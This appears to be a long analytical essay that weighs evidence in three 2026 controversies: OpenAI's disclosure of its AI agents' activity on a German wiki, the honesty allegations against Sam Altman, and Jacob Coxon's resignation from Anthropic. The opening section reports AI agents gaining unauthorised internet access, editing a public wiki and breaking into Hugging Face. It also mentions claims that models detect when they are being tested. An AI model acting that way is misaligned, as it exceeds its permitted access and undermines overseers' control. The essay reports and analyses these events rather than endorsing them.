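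That is probably too generous. Willison's timeline shows about 13,000 of the edits in the week from 16 June, and that burst could have attracted a visitor just as the agents' task was ending on its own. If the visit had to fall between 16 and 22 June, the chance of a coincidence rises to 1 in 7, the ratio falls to 4.2, and belief reaches only 81%. A last flurry of edits, on another topic, followed on 1 and 2 July, so if OpenAI did intervene, it may not have stopped all the edits.

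Records of visits to a website don't show who inside a company knew about them. An engineer might have found the wiki, switched off the agents and told nobody senior. Reuters needed its unnamed sources to report that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident and kept it quiet. The sources said the officials had found out "weeks ago", but 21 June was more than ten weeks before the story. Both timings could be right if staff acted in June and executives heard later in the summer. By 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman wrote that the company had kept the activity quiet for months.

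The difference matters because the attack on Hugging Face took place between 9 and 13 July. Von Arx wrote that it would probably not have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity first. Mowshowitz (2026) states flatly in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI knew about the activity before the attack. The visits support the claim that somebody on OpenAI's network knew, but Reuters' sources do not clearly show that the people who could have decided to disclose it did.

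On 31 August, four days before the story, OpenAI answered a letter from members of Congress about its security incidents. Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained in his response that a footnote in OpenAI's answer acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. He had asked how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, so the company evidently knew of something from those months. But the words he quotes don't mention a wiki, and they might refer to another event described in his letter, when agents breached OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI staff member who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", which is equally unspecific.

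OpenAI said publicly that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, "largely as a research question". It had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it, but it saw the wiki activity as more of the misbehaviour it had already described in research publications. By giving reasons for not announcing the wiki activity, OpenAI came close to admitting that it had known about it. But it did not say what it had known or when it had learned of it, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

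Mowshowitz calls the silence a cover-up, mainly because the reply to Congress left out the wiki although one of the questions fairly clearly asked about such cases. Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to hide something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. His objection is weaker than it seems, because that evidence had been there since May and hardly anyone had noticed it. Still, while nobody disputes that OpenAI failed to announce the incident, "cover-up" is a claim about its motive, and staff who regarded the messages as a research curiosity would also have said nothing. Leitner's account counts slightly against that innocent explanation, because he said that OpenAI had still not been in touch by 9 September, although his site's operator had had to clean up after its agents.

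The date of OpenAI's incident report about the wiki could show whether the company knew of the incident before Reuters published. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report, but according to Nolan it would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had known and had told a regulator but not the public. A later date would not show whether the company had known earlier.

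The legal deadlines don't help to date it. Nolan writes that the EU's AI Act gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents and two days to report the worst. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed sets no deadline for an event of this kind.

### Whether anyone pressed staff to stay silent

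Reuters also reported that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity. Four people familiar with the matter said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Three days later, *Fortune* gave a different account of both the allegation and the denial.

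| Account | Who | What they did or did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September | Others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers | Resisted efforts to widen an investigation |
| OpenAI's reply | Its legal team | Did not discourage investigation of "the incident" |
| Nolan, 7 September | OpenAI executives | Pressured employees to keep quiet |
| Nolan, on OpenAI's reply | Company lawyers | Did not pressure employees |

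Nolan attributes her version to Reuters and to unnamed OpenAI employees it quoted. The Reuters story never calls its sources employees or reports that anyone told them to keep quiet. It reports that the company kept the incident secret and that some people opposed a wider investigation. Either could happen without anyone pressing staff to stay silent, so *Fortune* adds no evidence on this point to what Reuters had published.

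The narrower allegation, that people resisted a wider investigation, does have four sources. Willison explains that "people familiar with the matter" means anonymous insiders whom Reuters' reporters and editors find credible. The phrase doesn't show whether they attended the meetings or heard about them later. All four may have seen lawyers object, or three may have heard about it from the fourth, which would leave only one witness. Reuters also doesn't say whether the two people who told it about OpenAI's knowledge were among the four. Readers can't ask the sources about this, as Reuters' reporters could.

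OpenAI's statement of 5 September makes the two sources more believable, because it fits what they had said about what the company knew. If they were also among the four, that is a modest reason to trust the four about the investigation. It is only modest because a person can know that an incident happened and still misunderstand why a lawyer objected to a larger inquiry. The lawyer may have wanted to bury the matter, or may have thought the company should finish investigating one break-in before starting on something else.

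Willison calls OpenAI's denial "quite narrow". It denies that lawyers discouraged an investigation of "the incident", but doesn't mention managers, and Reuters' sources had described resistance to widening an investigation. OpenAI and all four sources could therefore be telling the truth if, for example, a lawyer approved a full investigation of the break-in but opposed extending it to other agents.

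An anonymous allegation of this kind is enough to justify an inquiry, and a newspaper may print it as its sources' account, as Reuters did, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI silenced its staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats pressed the company in October over its firing of safety researchers. Those firings don't establish the allegation either, because they don't show what anyone said about the wiki during the summer.

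OpenAI's internal messages and meeting notes from 21 June to 4 September could settle the claim. The most useful would be the investigators' requests to widen their work, the replies they received, and anything that managers or lawyers wrote to staff about discussing the wiki. A written order to keep quiet would prove the claim. If nobody finds one, the claim could still be true, because people often give such orders aloud, and somebody would then have to question the investigators and lawyers under oath. Some of the messages may be confidential legal advice, which OpenAI could choose to release but might not have to.

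In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had become aware that its agents might have used other sites, why it had not disclosed those incidents, and when it had told the safety committee that advises its board. Full answers would reveal much about who knew and when. He also asked whether the company had restricted what it gave METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups whose researchers had examined the Hugging Face break-in, and whether it had given them data on the German wiki. The answers would show whether OpenAI had kept the outside investigation narrow. But he did not ask whether anyone had resisted a wider investigation by OpenAI's own staff or told those staff to keep quiet.

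## The honesty allegations against Sam Altman, 2023 to 2026: testimony at second hand

The allegation that Sam Altman habitually lied to the people around him rests mostly on what colleagues remember him telling them, and partly on what one colleague told another. Reporters could check OpenAI's exit papers and the edit history of a German wiki, but no comparable record exists of a person's honesty. Since 2023 a law firm, a magazine and a federal court have each examined parts of the allegation. None settled whether it is true, but several accusers have had to explain how they knew what they alleged, some of them under oath.

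OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he was not "consistently candid" with the directors (Fortune, 2023). The board gave no example, so outsiders had no specific event to check. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and after five days the board agreed to take him back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed him, said he regretted his part. His regret was weak evidence against the accusation, because a director who saw the company about to collapse could regret the dismissal and still believe the reason for it.

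### The memo and its main source

Much of what the public knows about the evidence behind the dismissal comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever testified under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had sent a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak.

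OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him where he had got some of the claims. Most had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever learned of it | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati told him what Brad Lightcap had told her | Lightcap, Y Combinator's partners |
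| The payments company Stripe had essentially fired Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Murati told him | Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on the board that reviewed new models for safety | Murati's account and screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against each other | Murati told him | Amodei |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati criticised him | Material from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
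| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how he would run the company | His own dealings with Altman | Pachocki |

Sutskever testified that it hadn't occurred to him to ask Lightcap, Brockman, Kwon or Yoon, because he "fully believed" what Murati was telling him. Secrecy would have been a better excuse, since anyone he asked might have told Altman. Sutskever feared that if Altman heard about the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear", but he gave that as his reason for keeping the memo from Altman, not for failing to check.

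Even the last row of the table is only partly first-hand. Sutskever heard what Altman said to him, but he needed Pachocki's word or a document to know that Pachocki had heard something different. He also inferred that Altman was lying. A manager who changes his mind between two conversations, or who tells each person what that person wants to hear without quite promising it, will leave the same impression.

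Lawyers call this kind of evidence hearsay: a statement that somebody made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. American courts exclude it unless one of many exceptions applies, largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. Probability gives another reason for caution. Suppose a colleague would report that Altman lied to her in 80% of the cases where he had and in 20% of those where he hadn't. (These figures are invented, like the others in this section.) Her report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises belief from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the public hears only from a second person, who gets her report the wrong way round one time in ten. He will report a lie with probability

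(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74

if there was one, and with probability

(0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.26

if there wasn't. The ratio falls to 2.8 and belief reaches only 74%. With a third person in the chain, equally careless, it reaches 69%. However many people repeat the story, none of them can restore what the earlier ones lost unless somebody goes back and checks.

People who repeat a story are more likely to sharpen it than to reverse it outright. The claim about Y Combinator passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever to the directors, and nobody asked Sutskever how Lightcap knew. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has said publicly that it did not fire Altman. He says the partners told Altman that if he was going to run OpenAI full time, they should find somebody else to run Y Combinator, and he agreed. People could honestly disagree about whether that counts as being pushed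 out. The directors could have phoned Graham to get his version.

Screenshots are more reliable at second hand than gossip. Most or all of those in the memo also came from Murati, but a genuine message from Altman proves what he wrote, whoever hands it over. Even genuine screenshots could mislead if they were chosen selectively. The directors had asked Sutskever for *supporting* screenshots, and he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. A determined colleague could probably assemble an unflattering file on any chief executive who has sent thousands of messages, so fifty-two pages collected this way are weaker evidence than fifty-two pages drawn at random from the same inboxes.

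Eddy was defending OpenAI and picked claims that helped her, so her questions don't show how much of the memo Sutskever knew at first hand. He withdrew none of it. When she asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". His memo had invited such investigation by suggesting that the directors speak to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he recalled no discussion with the directors about doing so.

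### What the directors knew for themselves

The directors had also dealt with Altman themselves. Transformer lists examples that Toner gave on a podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman hadn't told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, hadn't told it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A director is a direct witness to what she was and wasn't told, and board minutes could confirm or refute the first two examples. But she would have needed another source to know that the safety information was inaccurate.

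Toner's most serious charge relied more on other people's accounts. Fortune quotes her saying that after she co-wrote a paper more favourable to Anthropic than to OpenAI, "Sam started lying to other board members" to push her out. By her description, he said these things to others, so she must have learned of them from her colleagues. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that several directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had given one of them the misleading impression that another wanted Toner gone. The best witnesses are the director who heard him say it and the director whose opinion he was describing. Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it, so Altman did not invent the idea that another director wanted her out. That leaves open whether Altman misreported a particular director's view.

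In *The Economist* that month, Toner and McCauley wrote of a "toxic culture of lying" at OpenAI, attributing the words to senior leaders who had spoken privately to the board. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* drops that attribution and presents the accusation as the two directors' own. Readers who saw the phrase there and again in an executive's complaint might count one source as two. Toner and McCauley's account is useful evidence that executives complained to them, but the allegation of lying rests on the executives' word.

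Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, replied in the same magazine. They did not deny that the old board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They said that the underlying model had been available for eight months and that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, which makes the omission less serious but does not disprove it. They also wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman highly forthcoming. This was first-hand evidence, but it concerned his conduct after he returned, not the earlier conduct in dispute. A chief executive who has just lost his job for lack of candour will be careful with his next board whether or not the charge was fair, so Altman's good behaviour in 2024 is weak evidence either way.

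### A review without a published report

Taylor and Summers relied mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The two formed the committee that interviewed several firms and chose this one (OpenAI, 2023). Unlike any outsider, the lawyers could put Murati's account to Lightcap, Kwon and Yoon and compare it with the company's records. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and that the board had full confidence in Altman. That board included D'Angelo, who had received Sutskever's memo and voted for the dismissal. His change of position is only modest evidence in Altman's favor, because by then he also knew what removing Altman would do to the company.

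OpenAI's summary does not address any particular alleged lie. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board's November statement had accurately recounted its reasons. This supports the view that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he had been less than candid, but it doesn't establish that he had been. WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors, customers or business partners. That list omits statements to the board, which were the subject of the directors' complaint.

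WilmerHale's most helpful finding for Altman was that his conduct "did not mandate removal". But conduct can include lies without obliging a board to act. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, and WilmerHale accepted that OpenAI's board had acted within its discretion. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. WilmerHale had interviewed him, so his testimony may partly repeat the evidence behind that finding.

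OODA Loop (2024) relayed the news that the lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had published only a summary. Toner complained that the company was withholding the full results. But the reporter Ronan Farrow later explained in Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, a podcast episode from The Verge, that the review had been kept out of writing. Companies sometimes prefer spoken findings because people suing them could obtain a written report, so this is only weak evidence that the findings were damaging. It does mean that outsiders cannot compare the summary with a fuller text. Sutskever, whom the lawyers had interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too far removed to judge the integrity of the investigation.

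### The magazine and the trial

Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people, and Altman several times, for the investigation that *The New Yorker* published on 6 April 2026. They also drew on internal documents and printed Altman's denials. They had no single document that proved the case, but they had "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" in memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes that phrase.

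Some of the hundred interviewees would have dealt with Altman themselves, while others would have known the famous episodes only by hearsay, so a reader has to sort them by how each one knew. Amodei's material is valuable because he left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so anything he compiled while he worked there cannot derive from a memo that Sutskever wrote in 2023. The two men were also not natural allies. Sutskever's memo dealt with an old dispute in which Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever testified that Altman should have refused outright. Complaints about the same man from opposite sides of a dispute, made years apart, corroborate each other better than complaints from friends. Amodei's present position gives him a motive to welcome the publication of his complaints, but it can't have been his motive for writing them.

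Three weeks after the article, Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. He alleged that Altman and others had betrayed the company's founding commitment to operate as a nonprofit, and his lawyers used the old complaints to attack Altman's credibility. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that they cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner. Murati's testimony mattered most for the claims in Sutskever's memo. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes a video recording in which she said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. The public no longer had to rely on Sutskever for her opinion of Altman. In the invented example above, hearing from the colleague directly would raise belief from 74% back to 80%. But her testimony and the parts of the memo that came from her still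 count as one witness's account.

Sutskever had conflicting interests. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* puts his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and he had said in his deposition that the company was probably paying his legal fees. He had also founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. But his OpenAI stake gave him little financial reason to call its chief executive a liar, so his refusal to retract the accusation counts for more than it would from someone without a stake.

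Including Toner, three people have described their own experience of Altman. Their accounts cover different episodes, which makes them stronger evidence than a single account. They are weaker than three independent accounts, however, because all three people were in contact in the autumn of 2023, directly or through Sutskever, while the case for dismissing Altman was taking shape. People who have discussed a man's dishonesty together tend to remember his ambiguous remarks as lies.

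The verdict did not test any of this because, as Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) points out, jurors never reached the merits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. According to Fortune (2026), her remark that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury was about when the time limit had expired, so it was not a comment on Altman's conduct. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but even a complete victory for Musk would have decided what OpenAI owed to its charitable mission, without requiring the court to determine whether Altman had lied to Murati or Toner.

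### OpenAI's counter-charge

On the day *The New Yorker* published its investigation, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that he urged them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk. According to Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*, Kwon also alleged that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, were colluding, and that Musk was "directing the circulation of false and wholly unfounded allegations in the press".

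His evidence for that last claim came from *The New Yorker* itself, in a passage that Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating 'Attacks'* reproduces. Farrow and Marantz had found that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, were circulating dozens of pages of research on Altman. The research covered shell companies and the contact details of his associates, and one intermediary claimed that people were tracking Altman's flights. Rivals were also spreading rumours of sexual misconduct by Altman, which the reporters wrote that they could not support.

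If the reporters are right, the dossier comes close to the definition of a coordinated reputational attack, because somebody was paying for damaging material to circulate through go-betweens. But the article established only that Musk had a connection to the intermediaries and had paid one, whereas Kwon wrote that Musk was "directing" them. Musk has also spread a groundless accusation under his own name. After the former OpenAI researcher Suchir Balaji died in 2024, the authorities ruled out foul play, yet Fortune (2025) reports that Musk posted "He was murdered". An accusation against OpenAI that rests on Musk's word therefore deserves very little weight.

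The case against Zuckerberg is much weaker. In text messages that became public in March 2026, Musk asked him whether he was open to joining a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property, and Zuckerberg suggested a phone call. The messages were about buying assets and contain nothing about Altman's reputation. According to *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Asks State AGs to Probe Musk's 'Anti-Competitive Behavior’*, OpenAI had already stated in an August 2025 court filing that Zuckerberg had not joined the bid, which further weakens the messages as evidence.

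Spokespeople for Musk and Meta did not immediately answer Russell's questions. The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, said only that his office was reviewing the letter, and neither state appears to have announced any finding by December 2026. Both offices had their own interest in the matter, since they had agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Kwon reminded them of this, writing that Musk's court filings implied they had not investigated the plan thoroughly. A month later a coalition of more than fifty labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the same agreement because of evidence from the trial, as Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes. These groups also coordinated their effort, but they acted openly as a coalition and cited evidence that anyone could examine.

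OpenAI had tried to link its critics to Musk before Kwon's letter. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes an earlier letter in which OpenAI defended its restructuring and attacked those who opposed it. In 2025 OpenAI also served subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, on two small nonprofits. Encode had worked on California's AI safety law and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in court, and The Midas Project, a watchdog, had criticised the restructuring.

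OpenAI asked Encode for documents on any part Musk had played in Encode's founding and for its communications with him and Zuckerberg. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI #15* that Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, answered that no such documents existed. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project replied that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said "man I wish". Fortune (2025) quotes him complaining that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of all the journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others his group had talked to about the restructuring. Kwon defended the subpoena to Encode by saying that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding.

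That was a fair reason to ask about money. Bank records or a sworn answer would have settled whether Musk paid either group, and OpenAI does not appear to have published anything from the subpoenas showing that he did. A list of the journalists and former employees a critic has spoken to is poor evidence of who funds him. But it would let OpenAI see who had been talking, and people who expect to be identified are less likely to talk. Former staff had only recently been released from exit agreements that forbade them to criticise the company.

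### What proof of coordination would change

If the attorneys general found that Musk had commissioned the whole dossier, claims that appear only there would lose what little support they had. A researcher hired to damage someone will include false damaging claims almost as readily as true ones, perhaps 50% of the time against 60%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If good reporters then investigate a claim and find no support, when they would have found it 60% of the time for a true claim and 5% for a false one, that failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.5, so the claim would be less believable than before anyone made it.

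The finding would not have that effect on Sutskever's memo. He wrote it in 2023 for three directors and tried to make sure nobody else would see it, which suggests it was not part of a publicity campaign. The public can read Sutskever's deposition because of Musk's lawsuit, and Musk's lawyers chose which of the old complaints to put to Altman in court. That affects which evidence reached the public, and a careful reader would allow for witnesses favourable to Altman whom those lawyers had no reason to call. But OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined too, and Eddy exposed how much Sutskever had taken on trust.

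A campaign would damage the original allegations only if it had reached the people who made them. In the deposition, Eddy asked about Toner's links to people close to Anthropic and whether any director had heard from that company in November 2023. Sutskever answered that he had heard speculation but nothing definitive. He testified that, on the weekend after Altman's removal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and that he recalled Toner as the most supportive. Talks that began after the dismissal are weak evidence of a plan before it. Messages from early November in which Anthropic encouraged the directors to act would be much stronger evidence, because they would point to a motive that Toner had concealed. Even those messages would not undermine Murati's account of her own conversations with Altman unless she had been part of the plan.

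OpenAI has always been able to get some of the missing evidence. One of the memo's more specific charges is that Altman misrepresented Kwon's opinion to Murati. Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. Kwon, who signed the letter about Musk, knows what his opinion was and what he told Altman. His answer would be more direct evidence about Altman's honesty than anything the attorneys general could discover about who paid for the dossier.

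## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, 2026: an insider accused of fronting a campaign

Jacob Coxon gave reporters much less to check than OpenAI's former staff and directors had. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he published no documents and accused nobody of a particular lie or broken rule. Much of what he wrote was about his colleagues' beliefs and what AI would soon be able to do. His critics investigated Coxon instead, and within three weeks had alleged that donors, political allies and a PR firm were behind him. They produced some evidence that he had help with publicity, but almost none that anyone else decided what he would say.

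### What he claimed

Coxon, 27, published seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September. According to CTV News, he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". He also predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power.

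As Stanciuc explains, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The admission is to his credit, since someone inventing a case against his employer would probably have claimed to have seen safety compromised. But it means that his charge of irresponsibility, at least against Anthropic, is a judgment that building this technology at this speed is irresponsible in itself, rather than an eyewitness report of misconduct. People can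 accept all his facts and still disagree with that judgment.

He said in the interview that it was "just a daily fact" of the work that AI models know when people are testing them and think about it. This claim was easier to check, because anyone who runs such tests can look for signs of it in the models' written reasoning.

### What his colleagues could confirm

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, another researcher there, also agreed publicly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes colleagues who called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate".

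Hubinger and Marks gave first-hand evidence of what people at Anthropic believe. They described their own views, under their own names, while the company employed them. But Coxon had written about "the people building AI", who number in the thousands, and a few people who chose to speak can't show how common the belief is among them. Colleagues who thought he was exaggerating may have kept quiet. An anonymous survey of staff would be a better test.

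TIME points out that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, had already signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That supports Coxon's account of what the industry's leaders think, but also makes it less of a revelation. Nobody can ask the executives whether his claim about what they say in private is right, because he named none of them.

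Hubinger did not agree with everything Coxon wrote. He put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade", or by about 2036, whereas Coxon wrote of the end of this decade. paddo's summary applies Hubinger's figure to "this decade", which shortens the period by about six years. In more of the reply, quoted by NDTV, Hubinger said he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about a superintelligence that might arise once AI systems began improving themselves. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system, but believed the company was "trying its best". That is hard to reconcile with Coxon's view that it was not acting responsibly.

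Neither colleague could confirm the forecast. If a thousand employees gave Hubinger's figure of 10%, the public would learn only what those employees think. The company's record on smaller predictions is a better guide. Hubinger mentioned that Anthropic had said AI was speeding up its own development faster than the company had expected, so in that case the company's earlier forecast had given too little cause for alarm.

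Amodei, too, said he was mostly on Coxon's side, but he also released a plan under which Anthropic would keep developing its models, so he evidently did not accept that continuing was irresponsible. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. But an admission is strong evidence mainly when it harms whoever makes it, as OpenAI's apology over its exit papers did. Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) notes, has long presented itself as the lab most concerned about AI's dangers, so its chief executive had little to lose by agreeing that AI is dangerous.

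### How long he was there, and what he gave up

Published accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) says six weeks, without citing a source. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) cites Business Insider for "a matter of months", following a period at OpenAI that began in 2023. Coxon told Axios that he stayed four months. He added that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their equity vests and that he left two months short of that, which is consistent with four months but not with six weeks.

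All those figures came from him, so their agreement shows only that he was consistent. Still, he knows when he started work, and it would have been foolish to lie about a date that Anthropic could easily correct. Four months is the best estimate, so he probably arrived around May.

Coxon had little time to judge Anthropic, though he had spent close to three years at OpenAI. His job also limited what he could see. A pretraining researcher learns how fast the models are improving and how hard his team is working, but he does not normally attend the meetings where executives decide what to release. Will DePue, a former colleague, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Coxon was a "normal researcher", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026).

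Coxon gave up the chance to earn his equity by staying another two months, which Axios described in its headline as "gave up his equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was ready to lose equity he had already earned. Coxon's loss is still some evidence that he was sincere, because someone who cared only about money would have waited. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew what the shares were worth and whether anyone had promised him another income.

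A campaigner might also have left before his equity vested. Coxon's would have vested in about the second week of November, just after the midterm elections and too late for anyone who hoped to influence voters. But a person who gives up money to influence an election presumably believes in the cause. Coxon's early departure is therefore evidence against the theory that somebody paid him to say things he didn't believe, but hardly any evidence against the theory that he had allies.

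Coxon also still owns equity in OpenAI, which could lose value if public alarm leads to restrictions or gain value if the alarm persuades investors that AI will soon be immensely powerful. The equity therefore gives him no clear motive either way. He told TIME that he hoped to do public communication work like that of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo started. Attention would help with that, so he did stand to gain from it. But he volunteered this plan, and someone with a secret agenda would have been more likely to hide it.

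### Friends, funders and a convenient week

According to Pearl, Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, so he had planned his announcement. Sincere people also plan their announcements. Four days earlier, the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki had given their report exclusively to Reuters. Newspapers give more space to a story that no competitor has, so anyone who wants the public to hear a warning has reason to offer an exclusive.

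Parker Thayer began by analyzing the first accounts to share the post and their funders. This was sensible, because hardly anyone had heard of Coxon and somebody had to notice his post. However, the first people to share a warning about AI will nearly always be people who already worry about AI. Many of them know each other, and a sincere man might well ask his friends to share his post.

They are also likely to have funders in common. Goertzel (2026) writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that much of the money comes from Good Ventures, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up. It is the main funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards rogue AI as one of the greatest dangers. If half the people who follow AI safety closely had worked for a group with Good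 Ventures money (an invented figure), about ten of the first twenty people to share Coxon's post would have that link, even if no two of them had ever spoken.

To show that the pattern was unusual, Thayer would need to compare it with other cases. He could look at who first shared Jan Leike's posts when Leike left OpenAI in 2024, or who first shared a popular post about AI safety that nobody finds suspicious. If the same people appear just as quickly, the pattern he found is that of a community. Evidence of an organised operation might include accounts that quoted Coxon's words before he published them, concealed payments, or used false names, as in the proven campaigns against OpenAI and rare-earth companies.

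The size of the audience also made people suspicious. By paddo's count, the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. But Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that insiders had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. The same donors were funding the same groups for much of that time. If their network explains Coxon's success, it is unclear why it did so much less for his predecessors.

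A new PR firm might explain this, but so might the news. AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers over the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that, in the week of the resignation, the United Nations' human rights chief called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes AI as already a central issue in the midterms.

These events also weaken the argument from timing. Stauffer observes that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations, but a week without some relevant political event would have been hard to find in the autumn of 2026. If three weeks in four contained a relevant bill, hearing or campaign event, a resignation on a random date would coincide with one 75% of the time, so the coincidence could raise the odds that the timing was planned by a third at most. A message asking Coxon to wait for a particular bill would be far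 better evidence of planning.

Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, makes a better case because it concerns Coxon's own past. He reports that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds, and that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures. The scholarship figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Thayer works for the center, a conservative research group, so he and Goertzel are not independent sources on the figure. Goertzel concedes that it is "online gossip" for now, since the records that name recipients no longer seem to be public.

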